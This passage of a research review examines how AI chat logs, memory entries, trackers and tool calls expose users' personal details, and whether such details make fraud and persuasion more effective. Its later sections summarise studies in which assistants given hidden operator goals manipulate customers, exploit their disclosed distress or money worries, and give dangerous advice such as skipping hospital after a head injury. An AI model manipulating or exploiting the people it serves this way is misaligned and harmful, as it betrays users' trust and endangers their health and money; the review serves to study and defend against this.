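Some of these successes were easy. One of the facts was the person's level of distress, for which the survey had only three possible values, so a model allowed three guesses was almost certain to be right. The simulated users also talked at length about their symptoms. Wang and colleagues compared the conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found evidence of how depressed someone was in 86 per cent of the simulated conversations but only 27 per cent of the real ones. Evidence of the person's sex appeared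 in 25 per cent of the simulated conversations and 86 per cent of the real ones. Both sets contained evidence on about nine of the 21 facts. Real conversations may therefore be just as revealing overall, with more biographical and fewer clinical details, but the researchers could not check whether guesses about real clients were accurate because they lacked the true answers.

The comparison also gives some idea of how fast moods change. The researchers scored the emotional tone of each turn from its words, and the scores varied far more between turns in the real sessions. Real clients also took shorter turns, and an average over fewer words varies more, so the measured gap probably exaggerates the difference in feeling. Even so, if moods can shift within a single session, a stolen log goes out of date quickly.

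A thief might still learn Maureen's habits from an old log. If she writes about her mother mainly late at night, he could send his message then, even without knowing her mood that particular evening.

### Memory as a ready-made profile

An assistant's memory condenses the log into a short list. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 65 people, most of them in Europe or the United States. That is an average of about 32 notes each, which anyone could read in a few minutes. Users had asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 4 per cent of cases. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but ChatGPT clearly added the great majority of notes on its own.

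Slightly more than half of the entries contained psychological information, broadly defined. Of these, 73 per cent recorded a desire (including preferences and goals) and 14 per cent recorded an emotion. This fits OpenAI's stated policy of saving details that will stay useful. Maureen's saved memories would probably include the clocks and the search for a care home, but not the night she could not sleep.

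Under the policy, ChatGPT is also not supposed to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but it sometimes did. Dash and colleagues estimated that 35 per cent of the people had health information in their ChatGPT memory, and that 28 per cent of all entries were personal data under European law. These figures are rough because a model labelled the entries, and its labels for these legal categories matched those of human checkers in only 74 per cent of a sample.

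A second check, again by a model, rated 77 per cent of entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what people had written, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

The list saves an attacker only a little work, since automated profiling already takes little effort. Its usefulness depends on how much it contains that the person never posted. Users can review and delete entries, which is probably the easiest way to limit what a thief with their password would find.

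Users can also try to reveal less. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn statements about the user into general questions. For example, "How can I pay for my mother's care?" might become "How do people pay for care?" More than 94 per cent of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user.

People have trouble recognising what a model can infer from their writing, and trouble hiding it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked what a model could infer from each. The participants did little better than chance. When the researchers told them what could be inferred and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, the participants succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Most of them paraphrased, which worked least well. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT was better than the participants at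 rewriting the texts, but anyone who uses it to hide a fact must first disclose that fact to ChatGPT. A program on the user's own computer would avoid that disclosure.

### Providers, operators and advertisers

The provider receives everything, because its computers run the model. A separate operator also receives the conversation, so there may be two copies under two sets of rules. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes services such as OpenRouter, which pass messages on to other companies' models. Duck.ai also does this, but first removes the IP address, the number that identifies a user's internet connection. This hides where a message came from, but if Maureen names the care home, the company running the model still receives the name.

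Zaman and Garimella point out that some conversation logs have gone into public research datasets and that courts have ordered companies to keep others. Users who want to leave less of a record can open a private or temporary chat if the service offers one. These chats don't use or add to the assistant's memory, and they typically aren't used for training. The provider still receives the text during the conversation.

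Advertisers can target people based on their AI chats without receiving a copy of the logs. In targeted advertising, the advertiser typically chooses a kind of audience and the platform decides which users fit, so the profile can stay with the platform. According to Jazlan and colleagues, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have both begun to carry advertising. They also cite a 2025 TechCrunch report that Meta planned to sell advertisements targeted using people's AI chats.

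A fraudster could benefit from that arrangement without stealing anything. If a platform let advertisers reach people worried about care fees, a bogus lender could show Maureen an offer without knowing she exists. If she clicked, he would learn that she probably belonged to the audience he had paid for. The danger depends on which audiences a platform sells, whether it excludes sensitive subjects and how carefully it checks advertisers. It is not new, since search engines have long sold advertising based on what people type.

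### Trackers

Most commercial websites carry trackers, which are scripts from other companies that count visitors and measure advertising. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 AI chat services in May 2026, of which 25 were general and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They opened accounts, asked a mixture of bland and sensitive questions, and searched the data leaving the browser. Conversation titles reached trackers from 21 services, and users' exact prompts from nine. (Both counts appear to include one company, iAsk, twice, once for its study tool and once for its wellbeing companion.)

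The leak is largely an accident of design. Trackers on a shop's website collect page titles, such as "Garden chairs", to record what visitors looked at. A chat service gives each conversation its own page and uses a summary of the user's question as the title. Maureen's might be "Paying for a care home". When she later reopens that conversation, the tracker registers a page view and sends the title to the company that runs the tracker.

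Bekos and colleagues examined nine of the leaking services more closely. Six leaked data as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier conversation. Some trackers collect more than titles. Microsoft Clarity, which lets a website's owner replay a visitor's session, collects the text on the page, including the prompt. You.com put the whole prompt into the page's web address, which Google's advertising scripts record by default.

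A conversation's title is much more useful to someone who knows whose it is, and most of the services that leaked titles also sent out email addresses.

| What the service did | Services |
|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 21 |
| Also sent the user's email address to a tracker | 19 |
| Sent both to the same company | 15 |
| Sent both in one request, or with a shared identifier | 8 |

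Many services sent the address as a hash, a code that is always the same for a given address. This is weak protection against a large advertising company, which can compute the hash of every address it already holds and look for matches. The general services sent Google and Meta the most requests containing conversation titles or prompts.

Of the specialised health services tested, only iAsk's companion mode was found to leak data. It sent out both the user's words and their email address in plain form. The education services in the test leaked the most.

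Jazlan and colleagues ran a smaller test, asking each of 20 chatbots one question about pregnancy tests. Seventeen shared information with outside companies, and most of those shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent Clarity readable text from both the prompt and the reply. None of the three is among the nine services that Bekos and colleagues found leaking prompts. The results may differ because the sites changed between the two tests, or because Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it. If decompression explains the difference, nine could be an undercount.

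Both sets of results apply to particular conditions. Bekos and colleagues connected from the eastern United States, used free accounts and agreed to tracking whenever asked. Someone who refuses consent, or lives where the law is stricter, may be exposed to fewer trackers.

Users have some good defences. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in private mode on the seven chatbots that offered it, and found no conversation text, identifiers or account details going to outside companies. Blocking tracker scripts in the browser would also have prevented the leaks that Bekos and colleagues observed. Privacy policies are less helpful, since those of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some of the companies that receive data but left out Clarity.

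The services can fix these leaks themselves by using vaguer titles, masking conversation text or removing the trackers. ChatGPT and Grok, which had both leaked titles, removed the trackers responsible during the study. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the leak, and six other services acknowledged the report or passed it to the relevant team. Class-action lawsuits against OpenAI and Perplexity make similar but so far unproven allegations about trackers.

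Neither study followed the text beyond the companies that received it. Google and Meta want it, if at all, for selling advertising, not for fraud. Trackers increase the risk of fraud indirectly, because each one creates another copy of a title or prompt that a thief could steal from a company the user may never have heard of.

### Traces left by an assistant's tools

An assistant that carries out tasks also sends information to outside services. If Maureen asks for directions to the care home, a mapping service receives the address. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what such requests reveal to someone who cannot see the conversation. An assistant carried out four tasks for each of 1,000 invented people, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Four language models then tried to recover 17 facts about each person from the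 record of requests and results.

The models got 26.25 per cent of the facts right (about 4.5 facts) from the record of a single task, compared with 17.97 per cent (about 3.1) when they guessed without any record. When all four of a person's tasks were linked, the figure rose to 32.77 per cent (5.6 facts). A mapping service that saw only its own share of the requests would learn less.

The models got only 35 of 16,000 specific identifiers right. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers had kept personal identifiers out of the tasks, and real users have to give an assistant a name if they want it to book a flight. Even so, these traces reveal much less than the conversation log, which an attacker would choose if both were available.

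AI assistants could often send less user data to third parties. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark passed the user's entire question to Google Maps to display a map of nearby shops. Genspark could have looked up the location on its own servers and sent only the coordinates.

### Thieves

To steal conversations, a thief needs the user's password, a copy of the stored data or software on the user's device. A browser extension can be that software. An extension with permission to read a page can read the conversation as displayed to the user, so encryption between the browser and the provider doesn't stop it. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious extensions that took conversations from ten AI platforms. They also cite an audit of nine AI browser extensions, which found that these can pass on sensitive page content, including what people type into forms.

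Removing extensions that don't need to read every page cuts off this route. Deleting old conversations limits what a thief can collect later but doesn't affect copies already taken.

None of the studies and reports cited here documents criminals using stolen chats to tailor a fraud. They show that outsiders can obtain conversations, and that someone used the malicious extensions to do so deliberately, but they don't show what happened to the text afterward. The scam network that OpenAI described in July 2026 relied mostly on scripts.

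This absence is hard to interpret because victims seldom find out where a caller got his facts. If a stranger quoted Maureen the right monthly fee, she would probably suspect a leak at the care home before she thought of her assistant.

Even a proven case might not count as a new route, because an extension that can read every page can also read Maureen's webmail, which contains the care home's invoices. Her chats would add only what she had never put in an email.

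## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion work better

A stolen log is more useful to a fraudster than a list of email addresses only if knowing about people makes them easier to influence. The phishing experiments tested this only roughly, and trials of political and commercial persuasion are often better controlled. In the better-controlled trials, researchers use the same model to write to everyone and vary what information about the reader they give it.

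### Trials in which tailoring helped

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a short online debate on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

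The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side were 81.2 per cent higher against GPT-4 with these six facts than against a human without them. This figure includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 as well as the effect of personalisation, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the effect of personalisation.

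GPT-4's odds were 1.219 times a human's without the facts and 1.812 times a human's with them, so the facts multiplied its odds by about 1.49. If 40 per cent of people would otherwise have reached some level of agreement, that would raise the share to about 50 per cent. This is a large effect, but it comes from 150 debates of each kind and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those without them.

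In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had older models write messages to suit people's personalities, moral values and other traits. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of these tests compared messages written for opposite or different kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts. An extravert might prefer the first because it is unusually good or because the second is unusually bad. An attacker without a profile would send a generic message, so the useful comparison is between that and a tailored one.

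The last sub-study made that comparison. The researchers already knew the personalities of 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement based on their most unusual trait. People who saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more in a hypothetical purchase. For Nike trainers, neither difference was statistically significant.

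Matz and colleagues originally planned to use each person's whole personality profile. When they tried this, ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait and never combined them into a message for one person. Newer models can presumably do better.

### Trials in which it added little

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. Most read one argument of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written about one of four policies. GPT-4 wrote some arguments with no information about the reader, some with up to nine true facts such as age, occupation and party, and some with false facts. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

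| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the difference between generic and correctly tailored messages was small enough to be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic message did significantly better. More facts did not clearly help either. Each additional fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

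Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written for a stereotype of them. Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected other experiments to find some advantage to tailoring messages.

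*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages, tailored messages and six-turn conversations in two experiments with about 1,800 people each. All three moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring had no clear advantage, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points. The researchers also had a model summarise each message's main argument, and found that the tailored and generic messages differed in wording but made largely the same arguments.

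The largest trial, published in *Science*, did find a benefit, but a very small one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of tailoring:

- giving the model the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it;
- training the model on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant;
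- using a second model, with all the same information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average persuasive conversation moved opinion. No method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as tailoring. The facts did not have to be right, as the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others.

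Tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people read experts' advice on a fictional flood barrier and then talk to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but with some people it referred to their work or hobbies when explaining them. These references reduced the assistant's effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale when its tone was neutral, but not when it was warm. People's decisions hardly differed between versions. In every group, more than half of those who had first accepted the experts' budget then rejected it.

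The assistant made the references explicit by announcing that it would explain things based on the person's background. A subtler attacker might avoid the penalty. Yazan and colleagues also point out that a well-known trial using chatbots to counter conspiracy beliefs tailored every persuasive conversation, so its success does not show how much the tailoring contributed.

An attacker working from the wrong profile could do worse than one who doesn't personalise at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people read appeals from six charities and then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Personalised appeals were more persuasive in one of the two experiments. In the other, appeals written for a different kind of person than the reader were less persuasive.

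### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in the trials above, did not know they were in a study. The researchers used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the team's own summary, says that software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew on the post alone. For personalised replies, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one through a knockout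 tournament.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0 per cent of the time, and generic replies 16.8 per cent. Replies from the model trained on successful comments earned one 9.0 per cent of the time, and replies from ordinary users 2.7 per cent. The figure for ordinary users is a looser comparison because they were not a randomised group.

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, leaving a sample of 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true effect of personalisation could be anywhere from −7 to +9 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether inferred attributes help. But it suggests that they were not the main reason the replies succeeded, since generic replies did almost as well.

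None of the forum's users had agreed to take part. The bots also invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Reddit called the work an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*) and threatened to sue (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*).

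The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had moved to personalisation without another ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A formal complaint to the university called for an apology and for the study to remain unpublished. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. Their university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher had reviewed every comment before it was posted. The researchers nevertheless abandoned the study, so these figures come from a summary they wrote while the experiment was still running.

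### Chat histories and passing moods

No trial covered here compares persuasion that uses the target's real chat history with a generic attempt. The closest is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and neither for a control group. It gave advice but did not try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

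People noticed the tailoring, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. It also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final task about new uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, about half a suggestion more per person. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

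After the first day, both tailored groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, and the researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise may have caused this reluctance.

The same problem affects the most direct test of adapting to a person's current mood. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. In some conversations, the model secretly received the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt to it. Before participants learned of this, they rated those conversations 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the others. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when the model had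 these signals and in 12 of 46 when it didn't.

These are large differences for such a small study, but the researchers removed the instructions whenever they removed the signals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what the model learned about the person. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which may have made it sound more confident. In a preliminary test, the instructions rarely produced visible adaptation without the signals, so the signals had some effect on the replies. But another person's heart rate might have had the same effect, and the study did not test this.

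A future persuader might learn from its own past conversations with a person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that stores, across several years of conversations, which tactics have worked on a person and which points they have conceded. A thief could in principle extract similar notes from a chat log if the log contained arguments as well as requests for help.

### A credible pretext and a convincing argument

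Tailoring seems to help much more in phishing than in persuasive conversations. Among the German university staff with public information, personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, whereas tailoring made Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations only about 5 per cent more persuasive. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because one study measured the share of people who clicked and the other measured the average shift in opinion.

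The most likely explanation is that getting a click and changing a belief require different things. An attacker who wants a click needs Maureen to notice the email and find it plausible that this sender would write to her about this subject. Personal facts help with both. She might open a message about an unpaid deposit at the right care home simply because it seems to concern her, even though it contains no real argument.

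Changing someone's mind about a policy takes reasons, and most reasons for or against sanctions on China apply equally to other people. This would explain why supplying more evidence increased persuasion much more than supplying facts about the listener.

Tailoring may also have a larger effect outside the trials than in them. Yazan and colleagues note that framing a message around someone's background is supposed to attract attention and interest. Researchers usually have participants' attention already because they pay them to read the message, whereas a fraudster has to attract it.

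Advertising falls in between, because people want different things from a product. A profile can help a seller decide whether to advertise Rome's museums or its nightclubs. Matz and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had more to personalise in adverts for a holiday than in adverts for trainers, which would fit their results.

Another possible explanation is that the persuasion trials used the wrong facts. Most relied on broad categories such as age and party, while the phishing emails could mention a person's field of work, and equally specific facts might make arguments more convincing too. The *Science* trial is some evidence against this, because its models could read participants' explanations of their opinions and still gained less than a point. But those explanations were about politics, where people may have less at stake than in decisions about their own money.

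Pretexts and arguments also overlap, because people judge an argument partly by who is making it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people had reason to think it was partisan. An attacker who convincingly poses as the care home's manager gains the manager's credibility, so a weak argument for paying today may be enough. None of the trials let a persuader use personal facts to impersonate someone the target already trusted.

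### What this predicts for conversation logs

If this explanation is right, a log should be most useful at the start of a fraud. An attacker could learn from it whom to impersonate, which bill to mention and perhaps what time of day to write. It should be less useful for convincing Maureen that a bogus investment is sound, because a generic pitch might work nearly as well. Such pitches are already easy to produce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models can now beat champion debaters at persuasion in text.

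An experiment could test whether a log helps more with the pretext than with the argument. Volunteers would hand over their chat logs and agree to receive simulated fraud at some point in the following months. One model would write every message, using the same channel and the same range of invented senders, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

- a generic message;
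- a message based on the person's public posts;
- a message based on the person's log;
- a message based on the log of someone similar.

The last group would show whether the log's contents matter or whether any message with similar detail would work as well. The researchers would count clicks, then have the same model try to persuade everyone to make a harmless but unwise choice, using the same information about them as before. The log should clearly affect clicks but have much less effect on the choice. The researchers could also use the logs to test the effect of mood separately, since they show when someone has just had a distressed conversation.

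The experiment would need to be fairly large. If 10 per cent of people clicked on messages based on public posts and 15 per cent clicked on those based on logs, researchers would need about 690 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the second figure were only 12 per cent, they would need about 3,800. It would be difficult to find that many people willing to share their logs, but if the model ran on their own computers, they could take part without giving researchers the text.

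## Assistants that turn a user's disclosures against the user

A fraudster who has read Maureen's log still has to reach her by email or telephone and win her trust. An assistant already has her attention, and she tells it about the fee and the sleepless night while both are troubling her. Researchers have measured what assistants write when a business gives them a hidden goal and, separately, what people decide after talking to such an assistant. No study has yet combined the two, so it is unclear whether using someone's distress makes bad advice more effective or only more objectionable.

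### How to measure exploitation

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models in the role of customer assistant for fictional companies. They prepared 540 everyday decisions, 45 in each of 12 fields such as health, insurance and travel, and each decision had two options. In one, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The experiment went as follows:

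1. The researchers asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, without giving it any goal. They kept a decision only if at least 12 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80 per cent of those agreed.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal and wrote it into the system prompt. One model had recommended the refund all 20 times, so its goal became selling the voucher.
3. They wrote the customer's messages in pairs that differed by one sentence. In one message the customer was very anxious, short of money, ignorant of the subject or without anyone to ask. In the other, the control, the customer reported the opposite.
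4. They varied the operator's instructions. Some prompts contained no goal and some simply stated it. Others also told the model to hide the goal, presented it as approved company policy, or promised points for success and told the model to consider the customer's wants and fears.

There were 8,100 combinations of model and decision, of which 7,745 remained after the first step. Each of those produced 80 replies (four situations × two messages × five sets of instructions × two attempts), or 619,600 in all.

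Two other models then labelled every reply for whether it pushed the customer towards the goal, and whether it exploited the customer's disclosures by using them as a reason to take that option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Neither sympathy nor using the customer's situation to argue against the goal counted as exploitation. On replies where two human annotators agreed with each other, the models' shared verdict matched theirs 96 per cent of the time. But the models agreed with each other much less often about exploitation than about pushing.

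Counting exploitative replies is not enough to show that a model picks on vulnerable people, because it can use good fortune as a lever too. If a customer says money is no object, the assistant can suggest that she may as well buy the dearer plan, and the judges would label that exploitation. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences, which compares two changes. These rates are invented to show how it works:

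| Customer's message | Exploitation with no goal | Exploitation with a goal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short of money" | 4% | 29% | 25 points |
| "Money is not a problem" | 3% | 16% | 13 points |

The goal made exploitation more common for both customers, by 25 points for the one who disclosed a weakness and by 13 points for the other. The 12-point difference is the extra exploitation caused by disclosing the weakness. A difference of zero would not show that the model was harmless, because the goal could have increased its use of poverty and comfort as leverage by the same amount.

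### What the assistants wrote

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The table gives the share of replies that pushed it, both for the open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and for four commercial models.

| Model | No goal | Told to hide the goal | Goal simply stated | Points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-source models (pooled) | 13.9% | 26.2% | 54.1% | 69.3% |
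| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 49.4% | 88.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 28.2% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

A company's assistant can reasonably follow instructions to push a sale, as a shop's salespeople do, but customers would not expect it to use their own troubles to do so. Twelve of the 15 models did this with distress or financial strain. When the prompt only stated the goal, disclosing distress raised exploitation in the open-source models by 6.7 points more than the control message did, and disclosing money worries raised it by 10.4 points. When the prompt offered reward points, the effects grew to 11.6 and 15.8.

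Of the other two disclosures, having nobody to ask made no difference. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot, perhaps because an assistant can flatter a customer's expertise.

The models mostly offered anxious customers relief, presenting the operator's option as a way to stop worrying. For customers short of money, they presented it as a saving or an investment. In the open-source models, distress mattered most when the operator wanted to sell something costlier or faster, and money worries mattered most when the operator wanted the customer to skip a precaution. Gemini-3.6-Flash advised an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to hospital. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop a course of antibiotics on the fourth day.

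Maureen has disclosed both of the things that models exploited most. If a lender ran her assistant, the assistant could present an expensive loan as a way to stop worrying about the fee.

Telling the models to hide the goal roughly halved how much the open-source models pushed and eliminated their extra exploitation of distress. The effect of money worries barely changed, at 10.2 points. A likely reason is that an argument about cost can pass for neutral advice, while emotional reassurance followed by a recommendation sounds like a sales pitch.

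The results for the GPT models show that this behavior is not inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in nearly a third of replies when the prompt simply stated it, but its effect for financial strain was −6.7 points, meaning the goal increased exploitation more among customers who said they had money. In one case, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy a $120 seat reservation that the operator wanted it to sell. Newer models are not always safer, though. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model tested, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for financial strain. Jiang and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models.

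These were single replies to invented customers, so the rates may not carry over to long conversations. The goal also always contradicted the model's first recommendation, which makes the instruction's effect easy to see but leaves out businesses whose product the model would have recommended anyway. And that first recommendation is only a proxy for the customer's interests, since the model can be wrong.

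### What people do with the advice

No customer read those replies, so evidence on decisions has to come from other studies. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases or about personal troubles such as a quarrel with a friend. For each decision, they rated one good option and three harmful ones, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

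In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal adviser and 28.3 per cent with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8.) In the personal decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. *PNAS* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version reports an increase of roughly five to eight times in the odds of preferring the inferior option.

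The psychological tactics added almost nothing to the rate of harmful switches, which was 59.6 per cent for purchases and 41.5 per cent for personal troubles. They may have made the adviser's hidden motive slightly easier to notice. In the financial group, 13.2 per cent of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted when the hidden-goal adviser did not use the tactics, and 28.9 per cent did when it used them. At least three quarters of participants in every group still called their adviser helpful, so a business that relies on customer satisfaction scores would probably not notice that its assistant was giving bad advice.

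This comparison is imperfect because the helpful adviser also changed people's minds, moving them to the best option in 31.7 per cent of the financial cases. Some of the gap therefore reflects good advice that the other groups never got. A comparison with no adviser gives a cleaner measure of the damage.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) made that comparison in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. One of them was always the better choice, though the fees made it look like a trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone invests $100 a month. The first fund charges $1 per purchase and 10 per cent at the end, leaving $99 × 0.90 = $89.10 before any growth. The second charges $4 and 5 per cent, leaving $96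 × 0.95 = $91.20. The index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so the second fund pays more whether the market rises or falls.

A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, correct choices fell by 29.3 points. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports this as a fall from 64 per cent to 34 per cent and gives the number of participants as 3,700. Human amateurs who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund also lowered correct choices, but the chatbot lowered them by 13.6 points more.

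The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they were told it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. The most obvious remedy, a notice telling Maureen that the assistant earns money from the lender it recommends, may therefore not work. People may not know how to discount advice they cannot check, and working out the fees was what they wanted help with.

The largest experiment, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency on half of these people, and not to deceive the other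 half or invent facts.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one of the techniques when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. The instruction made much less difference to what people did. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, both also led more people than the cards did to stake part of their bonus on the strategy they had settled on, and the manipulative version was ahead of the other on only one of four measures.

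On health, however, the plain hidden-goal version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, and only the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards did. The health cards were reviews by other people, which may have made them unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, and its built-in caution on the subject may have made it less persuasive. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

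People were less likely to end up agreeing in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade the person. Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual techniques, so either explanation could fit the data.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in conditions closer to ordinary use. In the study, 1,035 people chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some of the assistants had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the person depend on them or spend more, and others had a benevolent one. A harmful goal doubled the odds that people moved towards the belief it favoured. Across the whole study, beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points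 on a 100-point scale, in one direction or the other, but most people moved little and a minority moved a lot.

The researchers then asked four models to predict each person's change of belief from the conversation. The predictions correlated moderately with the real changes (0.38 to 0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Adding the person's age, job, personality scores and values improved one model's predictions and made little difference to the others. If a model cannot use a profile to predict how someone will respond, it may also be unable to use one to choose the right argument, which would fit the small benefits of tailoring in the persuasion trials.

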